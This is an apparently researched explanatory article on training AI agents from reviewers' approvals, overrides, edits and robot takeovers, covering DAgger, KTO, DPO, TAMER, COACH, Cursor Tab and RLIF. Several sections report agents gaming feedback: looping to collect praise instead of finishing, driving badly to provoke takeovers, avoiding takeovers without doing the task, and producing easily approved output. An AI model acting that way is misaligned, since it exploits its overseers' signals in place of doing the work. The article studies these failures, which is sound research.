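# Human approvals and overrides as a training signal for AI agents

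## What does it mean to train an agent on approvals and overrides?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing one action after another, such as clicking a button, sending a message, running a command or turning a steering wheel. Organisations that deploy agents often have a person, the reviewer, decide whether a proposed action may go ahead. An approval lets the action through unchanged, a rejection stops it, and an override is a rejection in which the reviewer also supplies or performs a different action. Training on approvals and overrides means using records of these decisions to change what the agent proposes in future.

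In an invented example, a customer complains to a bank's support desk about a double charge, gets an explanation and writes "ok, thanks". The agent proposes closing the chat. The operator, who is the reviewer here, notices that nobody has returned the money, rejects the proposal and opens a refund form. Such disagreements are common. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) sorted 9,370 rejections from a working support system in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*. In 1,899 of them, the model had suggested closing the conversation while the operator carried on with the work.

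The operator's decision leaves a record something like this:

| Field | In this case | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Recent chat messages, customer profile, open screen | The context in which the lesson holds |
| Proposed action | Close the chat | A sample of what the current agent does here |
| Verdict | Rejected | A yes or no on that one action |
| Replacement action | Open the refund form | An example of what to do instead |
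| Time taken | 14 seconds | A hint of how closely the operator looked |

The situation is the hardest field to record correctly. Borovkov and colleagues store the last 30 chat messages, the customer's profile, the procedure on the screen and any company-wide announcements. If the operator learned about the missing refund from a phone call that isn't in the log, the log doesn't show the reason for the override, and the agent can learn only a coincidental pattern from it.

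The verdict is a single bit, so it doesn't record the operator's reasons. Rejecting "close the chat" may mean that closing was wrong, too early, or just not how this operator likes to work. Approval means the action was acceptable, but the same operator might have chosen a different one without seeing the suggestion. The replacement action carries more information, since it picks out one action from the dozens available. But the log doesn't record what the rejected action would have led to, because once the operator opens the refund form instead of closing the chat, the conversation continues from there. Borovkov and colleagues point out that such logs therefore support lessons about single steps only.

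The time a reviewer takes to approve or override an action is evidence about the reviewer more than about the action. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes thinking time as "meta-feedback", a clue to what the person knows. A two-second approval of a long plan probably deserves less weight than a forty-second one, although a long pause can also mean that the reviewer was interrupted.

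### Rewards and imitation

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in a given situation. In current systems, the policy is a neural network. Training changes the policy, and there are two broad ways to do it.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, which are numbers attached to actions or outcomes. The agent acts, the situation changes, a reward arrives, and the cycle repeats. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets out the standard formulation, in which training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent isn't told which action was right, so it has to try actions and see what rewards follow.

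Imitation learning trains a policy without a reward, using examples that pair a situation with an expert's action and adjusting the policy until its choices match the expert's. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats this as ordinary prediction, such as predicting the next click from the current screen. An override record can be used for either method, because the verdict can become a reward and the replacement action is already an example to imitate.

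### Why copying past work drifts

A support desk has plenty of logs of human operators at work, so the obvious first step is to train an agent to imitate them. But the logs record the situations that competent operators get into. If the agent opens the wrong form, it reaches a screen that few operators reached that way, and it has no example of how to back out. It is then likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from its training data.

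Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quantify this drift using a result two of them had proved earlier. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step, measured on situations from the expert's own runs, and the task lasts T steps. If each error stayed isolated, the expected number of errors would be εT. In the worst case, the first error leads to mistakes at every later step. Since that error can come at any of T steps and cause up to T further mistakes, the expected total can grow as fast as εT². For a 20-step task with a 1% error rate, the ceiling is 4 expected mistakes, compared with 0.2 if errors stayed isolated.

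Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. An expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the result.
2. The policy runs by itself, and the system stores every situation it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The expert states the right action for each of these situations.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, a fresh policy learns from the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

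In early rounds, the expert may also take some of the actions so that a weak first policy does not spend all its time in states a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tried this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space. A policy that learned only from a person's own laps kept falling off. More laps did not help because they were nearly all alike and did not teach the policy how to recover. With DAgger, which added a lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck up against an obstacle. The expert, here a planning program, always jumped from further back, so its runs contained no examples of getting unstuck.

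In the theory behind DAgger, the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own situations. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can fix a mistake in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to the task's length, T. When a mistake can't be fixed, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Opening the wrong form is fixable, but sending money to the wrong account may not be, which is a reason to have a reviewer stop actions before they happen rather than only label them later.

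The theoretical case has weakened somewhat since. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that DAgger's bounds assume the policy can achieve low error in the situations it visits, and that they do not guarantee performance on a finite amount of data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. They found that if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner's model is rich enough to represent that behaviour, plain cloning also avoids the quadratic growth, and asking the expert for labels along the way cannot improve on it without further assumptions. They still think interactive labels likely help in practice, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

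Experiments on language-model agents still favour labels from the learner's own situations, at least for small models. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained software agents to fix real bugs, with a stronger model as the expert. Their 8-billion-parameter agent solved 23.4% of the problems in a standard test set after cloning and 29.8% after DAgger. They also measured how far a 4-billion-parameter agent's choices differed from the expert's in situations the agent itself had reached. Under cloning, the gap shrank from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then widened to 0.126 as training went on, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

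An override log looks much like DAgger's dataset, since each entry pairs a situation the agent reached with an action a competent person took there. Borovkov and colleagues call their procedure "DAgger-like". But DAgger's expert labels every situation, whereas a reviewer answers only in the situations the system sends for review, and sees the agent's proposal first. An override also takes effect immediately. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, objects that in DAgger the human never takes control, so the learner can run into a catastrophe while it collects data. In one drone project that Goecks describes, people supplied the labels by watching a slowed-down video after each flight.

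### How approvals differ from other feedback

Much chatbot training relies on comparisons. A person picks the better of two outputs, and a model learns to score outputs in a way that makes such choices likely. The usual assumption is that the person picks the first output with probability 1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)), where R₁ and R₂ are the two outputs' scores. This ranks the outputs but doesn't show whether either is acceptable. An approval instead records a reviewer's judgment that a single action is acceptable in a live case. An override also provides a comparison, because the reviewer evidently preferred the replacement to the agent's proposal.

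Ratings given after the fact, such as a thumbs-up, are easy to collect, but *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes them as noisy, sparse and skewed towards coarse judgements. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in production, reports on training models to predict many kinds of user reaction. Only the predictions of whether the user would continue and whether the user would give a thumbs-up proved reliable enough to help select training data. Ratings are optional, so they tend to come from people who feel strongly. An approval gate makes the agent wait for an answer, so routine actions get verdicts too. The signal is less clear when a person only watches and may step in. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* allows that silence can count as agreement, but it is weaker evidence than an explicit approval.

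Where software can check the result, automatic tests can replace human judgement entirely. Li and colleagues describe the usual arrangement for coding agents, in which the tests run at the end and the whole attempt scores 1 or 0. Tests avoid the problem of reviewer fatigue, but they don't show which of forty steps went wrong, and nobody has written one for whether a customer's complaint is really settled. Human verdicts on single actions can address both problems, but they require a person's attention.

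Approvals and overrides are an attractive training signal because in many workplaces people already do the reviewing. If an operator must check each message before it reaches a customer, storing the decision takes little extra work, and the cases are ones the agent will actually face. An operator handling a refund wants to settle it and may not be thinking about teaching the agent. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) similarly argues that people who correct an assistant's drafts have a stake in their own problem, so their corrections should be of reasonable quality.

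Someone who reviews because the job requires it may come to approve from habit. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that a tired reviewer may accept any rationale that reads fluently, and that a system that counts such approvals as success can begin to produce whatever is easiest to approve without scrutiny.

### From praise to buttons

In 1988, Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a system that learned to steer a vehicle from human demonstrations. Live feedback on a machine's own behaviour became a separate research topic in the 2000s. Goecks recounts that Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal studied how people want to reward a learning machine. He also describes TAMER, a framework that let a trainer praise or criticise an agent's recent actions and then divided the credit among the steps responsible. Trainers' standards changed as the agent improved,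 so an action that was praised early on might later earn no praise. COACH, a later method, therefore treated the feedback as a judgement of how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour.

In driving and robotics, people went from commenting on the agent's actions to taking the controls. *Physical AI* covers HG-DAgger, in which an expert steps in when the policy struggles, and ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot asks for help in situations that are unfamiliar or look risky. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) formalized the accept-or-replace decision in general terms in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, treating the human as a function that receives a proposed action and returns either the same action or a different one. In their example, an agent on a grid tries to step into lava, and the human blocks the move and sends a penalty of at least 200 points,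 the same penalty the agent would have received for entering the lava. They used programs in place of the human because a real person would have had far too much to do.

Software agents have since made the decision a routine part of office work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sorting actions by risk. The agent reads files without asking, notifies the user when it drafts an email, and stops before the riskiest actions until the user approves, rejects or modifies the proposal. The user's past decisions can then change which actions need approval. For example, someone who always approves web searches stops being asked about them.

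## How does a yes or no become a reward?

The simplest method assigns a fixed reward to each outcome. Suppose an agent earns *a* when the reviewer approves its proposal, loses *b* when the reviewer rejects it, and earns 0 when it proposes nothing. If the chance of approval is *p*, a proposal earns *ap* − *b*(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*), so an agent that maximises this reward proposes only when *p* exceeds that threshold.

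Only the ratio between a and b affects the threshold. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%. A bank that wants its support agent to propose refunds only when operators would approve at least nine in ten could set a = 1 and b = 9. The penalty works because the agent can choose to propose nothing. An agent that must always propose something earns (a + b)p − b on average, and does best by choosing the action with the highest p, whatever a and b are.

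The reward also favours the proposal most likely to be approved, which may be a trivial one. A one-word correction that everybody accepts gets a higher average reward than a useful rewrite that half of people accept.

### Cursor Tab

The code editor Cursor trains its Tab model on such verdicts at large scale. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) illustrates the reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing when its chance of acceptance is above 0.25/(0.75 + 0.25), or 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance gets −0.15. The reward Cursor uses in practice also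 depends on the size of the suggestion, which presumably keeps the model from favouring trivial edits.

A filter could enforce a similar threshold without retraining the model. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, scored its suggestions with a small statistical model that used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. Jackson and colleagues chose to change the Tab model itself, so that it would stop producing bad suggestions and could use what it already represented about the code.

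They used a policy gradient method. Write πθ(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to action y in situation x, where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and R(x, y) for the reward. The average reward J then changes with θ as follows:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log πθ(y | x) ]

The term ∇ log πθ(y | x) is the direction in which to adjust θ to make action y more likely. For each suggestion, this direction is multiplied by the reward, so accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely. E averages the results over many suggestions. Showing nothing has a reward of 0, so it doesn't change θ directly, but it becomes more likely as rejections make the alternatives less likely.

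The average in the formula runs over actions drawn from the current policy, so each update makes the existing data out of date. Suppose programmers kept rejecting an old version's frequent suggestions to delete a line. Once the model has mostly stopped making those suggestions, training on the old log still penalizes them, and the log contains little about whatever replaced them. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users, collects their verdicts, updates the model and repeats the process. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. A support desk with a few thousand decisions a day would need far longer to collect a comparable amount of fresh data.

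The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model had shown 100 suggestions and programmers had accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and they would still accept about 25, while the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 75 to 54. The acceptance rate is close to what the training optimised, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the code.

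RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of the method. The simple formula doesn't specify what counts as a rejection or which training algorithm to use, so RLinf had to choose both. Its editor plugin reports a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, so a programmer who is still reading after 10 seconds is counted as rejecting the suggestion. GRPO, a common training algorithm for language models, samples several answers to the same request and scores each against the others. A programmer sees and judges only one answer, so RLinf instead used a version of PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

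RLinf didn't have enough users to test this properly, so another language model rated the completions in their place. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average test score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, while a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 6.5. The training loop evidently works with one rating per request, but the experiment doesn't show how programmers would have responded.

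### Why approvals don't add up

A code suggestion is nearly self-contained, but a longer task involves a series of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for the rewards that come later. This makes sense when each reward marks a separate event, such as a point scored in a game, but less sense for approvals, because a person who approves an action has usually considered its consequences already.

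In the case of the bank customer with the double charge, the operator approves opening the refund form because that leads to a refund. If training then adds the later approvals to the value of opening the form, it counts the refund twice. Longer routes also earn more reward. With a reward of 1 per approval, a route with three approved steps earns 3 and a direct route earns 1, although the customer gets the same money back.

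In the worst case, the agent never finishes its task, because it can earn more by repeatedly returning to an earlier situation and collecting praise on the way. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem. Trainers tend to praise more than they criticize. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game. If a loop earns 0.5 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, staying in it is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, which can exceed what the agent would earn by reaching the goal.

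Knox and Stone tested this with a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They used records from 19 trainers to model each trainer's feedback, then trained agents on these models at different discount factors (γ). Agents performed as badly as possible with all 19 models at γ = 1 and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. The failing agents nearly always collected more predicted praise than the successful ones.

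The trainers had originally been teaching an agent that looked only at immediate feedback, so they might have behaved differently with a far-sighted one. Knox and Stone therefore had people train agents live in a small maze at five discount factors. Each setting had only 7 to 10 trainers, but success again fell as the discount factor rose. An office agent whose reviewers approve nearly everything would have the same incentive to keep going, because if each harmless web search earns an approval, another search is worth more than finishing.

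One remedy was to make the task continuous. When the agent reached the goal, it went back to the start and could keep receiving rewards, so it no longer lost future rewards by finishing. Far-sighted learning then worked, and there was evidence that the agents had learned where the goal was as well as which steps to take. The remedy worked less well when the agent mostly updated its estimates for situations near its current position, as many algorithms do in larger tasks.

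Later work suggests a more general reason why approvals behave differently from rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) compares two accounts of how people judge a stretch of behaviour. They might add up its rewards, or they might consider its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Two stretches can both have rewards that add up to −2 even though one was the best available and the other wasted an opportunity. Only the regret account predicts that people will prefer the first, and it fits real human preferences better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the accounts coincide when both stretches start in the same place, have predictable consequences and run to the end of the task. An approval halfway through a job doesn't meet the last condition.

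### TAMER and COACH

TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoids the problem by never adding feedback up over time. It trains a model Ĥ(x, y) to predict the feedback the trainer would give to action y in situation x, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. This turns a reinforcement learning problem into ordinary prediction, because the trainer has already weighed the long-term effects of each action.

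TAMER makes no update when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. RLinf's ten-second rule is based on the opposite assumption. A drawback of TAMER's approach is that the trainer has to judge the agent's behaviour step by step. A far-sighted agent could instead learn the goal and find its own way there, perhaps by a route the trainer didn't know.

TAMER also treats feedback as a fixed property of an action, but people judge the same action differently depending on how the agent behaved before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a target quickly without crossing forbidden squares. Each dog spent two rounds behaving badly, passably or well. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, feedback on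 the first step of that route averaged +9.8 when the dog had behaved badly before and was now improving, −18.3 when it had behaved passably and −10.8 when it had behaved well.

COACH, the method they built on this result, treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage:

A(x, y) = Q(x, y) − V(x)

V(x) is the value function, the total future reward to expect from situation x if the agent behaves as it currently does. Q(x, y) is the total to expect if it first takes action y. The advantage, Q(x, y) − V(x), shrinks towards zero as y becomes the agent's usual choice, just as trainers' praise tapers off. COACH's update has the same form as the policy gradient above, with the person's feedback in place of R. The feedback already accounts for future reward, so the update doesn't need to add later rewards.

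MacGlashan and colleagues saw this difference when training a small wheeled robot. They taught a TAMER agent to stay still near a ball by giving it many rewards in quick succession. When they later rewarded it once for staying still, it drove off, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier total and TAMER lowered its predicted reward for staying. Under COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. One of the researchers used COACH to train five behaviours on the robot, each in under two minutes.

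Old verdicts in an approval log may therefore become outdated even when the task stays the same. An operator who approved when a weak agent opened the right form might later reject the same step for leaving out the amount. The effect is probably smaller at an approval gate than in the dog experiment, because the operator is deciding whether to allow an action, and the action's consequences don't depend on the agent's past behavior.

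### Learning from a rejection

The advantage view is a way to interpret numerical feedback, but most logs contain only a verdict, sometimes with a replacement action. Suppose that before training, the bank's agent gives a 50% probability to closing the chat, 20% to opening the refund form, 20% to asking for a card number and 10% to transferring the customer. The agent proposes closing the chat, and the operator rejects the proposal.

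If the log contains only the rejection, a policy gradient update makes closing less likely and spreads the freed probability over the other actions, with more going to those the agent already took more often. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per action, a single large update with a reward of −1 cuts the probability of closing from 50% to 34%. The refund form and the card number both rise from 20% to 27%, so the agent doesn't learn to prefer the refund form to the card number.

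In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from "not this one" labels, which rule out one answer without giving the correct one. In their example, a cardiologist can say that an illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. For a question with K options, they ask a randomly chosen specialist whether one particular option is correct. Let q be the share of questions with a "no" from the specialist on which the system didn't choose the option ruled out. The estimated accuracy is then (K − 1)q − (K − 2), which is 0.7 with four options and q = 0.9.

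Matching the precision of n full answers takes n(1 + (K − 2)/A) exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.7, that is about 4 exclusions per full answer with four options, and about 55 with forty. This is a good reason to ask the reviewer for a replacement when there are many possible actions.

The estimate also requires the excluded option to be chosen at random from the wrong ones. In an approval log, the excluded option is always the agent's own proposal, so q is zero for the agent that produced the log, and the formula gives a meaningless result. A team could get valid labels by also asking reviewers about randomly chosen actions, but this would take extra time.

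Training objectives can use a rejection, a replacement or both. Each objective is a loss, a number that training reduces. The table shows how three of these losses change if training lowers the probability of closing from 50% to 25% and raises that of the refund form from 20% to 40%. r(y) is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). To keep the arithmetic simple, β is 1 and z₀ is 0.

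| Record used | Objective | Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection of closing | KTO | 1 − σ(β(z₀ − r(close))) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Refund form as replacement | Imitation | −log π(refund) | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Rejection and replacement | DPO | −log σ(β(r(refund) − r(close))) | 0.69 | 0.22 |

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits logs in which most entries are a single yes or no. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives the method from a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. The loss for an approval is 1 − σ(β(r(y) − z₀)), and a rejection reverses the signs of r(y) and z₀. The term z₀ estimates how far the whole policy has drifted from its starting point, so the model gains little by making everything in the log more likely at once. The parameter β controls how quickly the loss flattens out and is usually set to 0.1.

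Because of this flattening, a label that strongly contradicts what the model has learned contributes almost nothing to the update, so a few mistaken approvals do limited damage. But a correct label on a rare and difficult case can lose its influence in the same way.

Approval logs contain many more approvals than rejections, and KTO handles this by weighting the two separately. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that the total weight of approvals is 1 to 1.5 times that of rejections. With 900 approvals and 100 rejections, each rejection should count for 6 to 9 approvals, or more where avoiding harm matters most. However, their own test used the opposite imbalance. KTO still outperformed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the pairwise method in the table, when they discarded up to 90% of the good examples and kept all the bad ones.

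Another test used only one output per question, which removed every pair and 72% of the data. A language model judged KTO's chat answers better than the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO trained on the full data, a difference within the margin of error. Researchers have since applied KTO to other kinds of model, including diffusion language models in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025).

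After an override, imitation raises the probability of opening the refund form but doesn't use the action the agent proposed. DPO uses both actions as a preference pair, but its loss depends only on how their probabilities change relative to each other. If the probability of opening the refund form fell from 20% to 10% and that of closing fell from 50% to about 6%, the DPO loss would again be 0.22, even though the agent would be less likely to take the correct action. Adding the imitation loss to the DPO loss penalises that drop.

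Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when the preference pairs contain few errors and contradictions, and KTO to do better when they contain many. KTO can also treat an override as two separate labels, a rejection of the proposal and an approval of the replacement. Ordinary approvals and overrides can then train the same model with one objective.

### Learning from an edit

An edit lies between approval and replacement, because the reviewer keeps part of the proposal. Suppose the agent now drafts "We have refunded £40. It will arrive today." The operator changes "today" to "within five days" and sends it. The edited message can serve as an example to imitate or as the preferred version in a pair with the original draft. The amount of editing can also become a negative reward. Here the operator replaced one word and added two, so the reward is −3/8, or −0.375, for 3 changes to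 an 8-word draft. This measure can miss how serious a mistake is. Correcting "£40" to "£400" would fix a far more serious mistake, but the reward would be only −0.125 because one word changed.

Imitating edited text also has a weakness, since people often stop editing when a draft is good enough. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) assume only that edits improve drafts on average. Their bound on the average shortfall grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the share of the gap between the draft and the ideal text that an edit closes. The bound can therefore double if edits close half as much of the gap. Their method trains on pairs of drafts and edits, and it learned faster on all three tasks they tried than the usual method of comparing two model outputs. Two model outputs may both be poor, whereas an editor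 can show the model something it would not have written.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* tests this trade-off with a language model playing the user. A thorough user edited to satisfy every preference on a hidden list, and a partial user edited for only some of them each time. The table gives the average edit cost (lower is better) after training on each user's edits, measured with a thorough user in both cases.

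| Training | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

On summaries, imitation helped a lot when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial, as the theory predicts. DPO alone did worse than no training in one case, and its models tended to produce repetitive text. Combining the losses worked much better for summaries but didn't help with emails when the edits were partial. The experiments leave out reinforcement learning on the edit cost, which proved too hard to implement, but they do use the cost of live edits to choose among several trained models. This method came within 0.16 of the best one in every setting, about the same worst case as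 the combined loss.

Smaller edits may make better training pairs. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark the passages they disliked and say why. A model then rewrote those passages one at a time, and each version formed a pair with the next. Training on these pairs worked better than training on pairs made by ranking two separate answers or by rewriting the whole answer at once. In the refund message, the draft and the edit differ only in the arrival time, so only that change in the text can explain the operator's preference.

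## What can be learned when a person takes over from a robot?

At an approval gate, the agent waits for a reviewer, whose verdict applies to one known proposal. A robot arm that moves several times a second can't wait for approval of each movement. Instead, a person watches it work, takes the controls when something looks wrong, steers for a while and hands control back. Robotics papers usually call this kind of takeover an intervention.

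When a person takes over from a robot, the robot has probably done something wrong, and what the person does next is probably better. Neither is certain, because the recording doesn't show which earlier step caused the trouble, and a person steering a robot arm with a hand controller can be clumsy. Training methods differ mainly in which of these two assumptions they rely on. HG-DAgger, the takeover version of DAgger, relies only on the second. It trains the robot to copy the person's actions and doesn't use what the robot did before the takeover.

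### Penalising the step before the takeover

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach. It gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid getting into that situation. The driver's decision to step in may be sound even if the braking is a poor example to follow.

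RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the robot's last step before a takeover and 0 to every other step. These are the only rewards, so nobody has to write a formula for success. Ordinary reinforcement learning then carries the penalty back to earlier steps through the value function. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a step that always leads to the penalised step two steps later has a value of −0.99², or about −0.98, so the robot has an incentive to change course early. RLIF adds the person's actions to the training data as ordinary experience, and the robot can learn better ones.

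Luo and colleagues compared RLIF with imitation in simulation, using programs of varying skill in place of the person. A program nearly always took over when a separate value function rated the program's action better than the robot's by more than a margin δ. In the table, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

| Task | Level of the program taking over | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
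|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

Imitation gets much worse as the program's skill falls, while RLIF declines far less. Random takeovers usually produce worse results than well-timed ones, which confirms that the timing is informative. Luo and colleagues also had a real person supervise a robot arm. The arm learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance, with a 100% success rate. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate.

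They also proved a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ min(V\* − V_judge, V\* − V_act) + δε/(1 − γ)

V\* is the value of the best policy, V_act is the value of the person's own way of acting, and V_judge is the value of the policy the person has in mind when judging the robot. The last term grows with the margin δ and with ε, the rate at which the trained policy's choices differ from the person's. The matching limit for DAgger has V\* − V_act in place of the minimum. Suppose the best policy scores 100, and a person scores 60 at the controls but judges the robot against a policy that scores 90. The main term is then 10 for RLIF and 40 for DAgger.

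The proof assumes that people follow the same rule as the simulated programs, deciding when to take over based on the value of the robot's current action. It also compares two upper limits, so it doesn't show that RLIF will do better in any particular case.

A reward that only penalises takeovers has another weakness, since the robot can avoid them without completing the task. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested RLIF's original reward on a simulated cabinet-opening task. For the first 3,000 training steps, it did about as well as a version that also rewarded success, but performance then dropped quickly. They attribute the drop to the robot mainly learning to avoid takeovers. In their comparisons, they therefore use a stronger version of RLIF that rewards success and penalises unsafe behaviour.

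### Giving the person's actions a high value

A third approach compares the two actions available at the moment of the takeover. Peng, Mo and colleagues, in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, record what the person does and also what the agent would have done at each step of the takeover. Training then moves the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the agent's action towards −1:

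loss = (Q(x, person's action) − 1)² + (Q(x, agent's action) + 1)²

Here x is the situation. This method has no reward, so Q is only a "proxy value", a stand-in for a true value. Training also moves the value of every recorded step, including those the agent took alone, towards γ times the value of the best action in the next situation. A step therefore also gets a high value if it leads to a situation where the agent knows what the person would do.

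In a driving simulator, an agent trained with proxy value propagation reached its destination on 86% of test drives after 40,000 training steps, about 14,600 of them with a person driving. The success rate was 4.5% for HG-DAgger and 46.5% for the best of the other methods that learn from takeovers. Without the second part of the training, which spreads values to other steps, the agent's success rate was 22%. In a second simulator, the gap was smaller, with 73% for proxy value propagation and 47% for HG-DAgger. Peng and colleagues ran the rival methods fewer times than their own because people's time was limited, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

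They also tried the more obvious approach of giving a reward of +1 for every step the person drove. The agent learned nothing useful, because it earned more reward by driving badly and making the person take over. With γ at 0.99, a 20-step takeover earns a discounted return of about 18, while driving well alone earns nothing. Setting the value of the person's action to +1 avoids this, because that value stays the same however long the takeover lasts. They also couldn't give the agent's replaced action a reward of −1 in the usual way, because nobody saw what that action would have led to.

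*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) gets more from the same comparison by predicting the situations that the agent's action would have led to over the next few steps and training the agent to prefer the person's action in each of them.

Both methods depend on the person's actions being good. Peng and colleagues list this among their assumptions and note that poor human driving damages learning.

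### Spreading the blame over several steps

An earlier step may contribute more to a takeover than the step just before it. Suppose a robot tilts a peg, pushes it down and jams it, and then the person takes over. RLIF penalizes the jam, although the tilt caused it. The value function can learn to rate the tilt lower too, but only after training on enough examples of tilting that leads to jamming.

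Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, penalise several steps directly and reduce the penalty for earlier ones:

new reward at step t − i = old reward − λρⁱ, for i = 0, 1, …, I − 1

Here t is the robot's last step before the takeover, λ is the largest penalty, ρ sets how fast the penalty shrinks, and I is the number of steps penalised. They use λ = 0.05, ρ = 0.6 and I = 3, which gives these penalties in the peg example:

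| Robot's step | i | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tilts the peg | 2 | 0.05 × 0.6² = 0.018 |
| Pushes it down | 1 | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030 |
| Jams it | 0 | 0.050 |

The total is 0.098, compared with a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 2 for failure. Only the first two takeovers in an attempt count, so that the penalties can't outweigh the reward for finishing. The tilt still gets the smallest penalty of the three, because the formula is based on how likely a step is to be responsible, not on what went wrong. An older method, Sirius, handles the same uncertainty by excluding a fixed stretch of the robot's behaviour before each takeover when choosing examples to copy.

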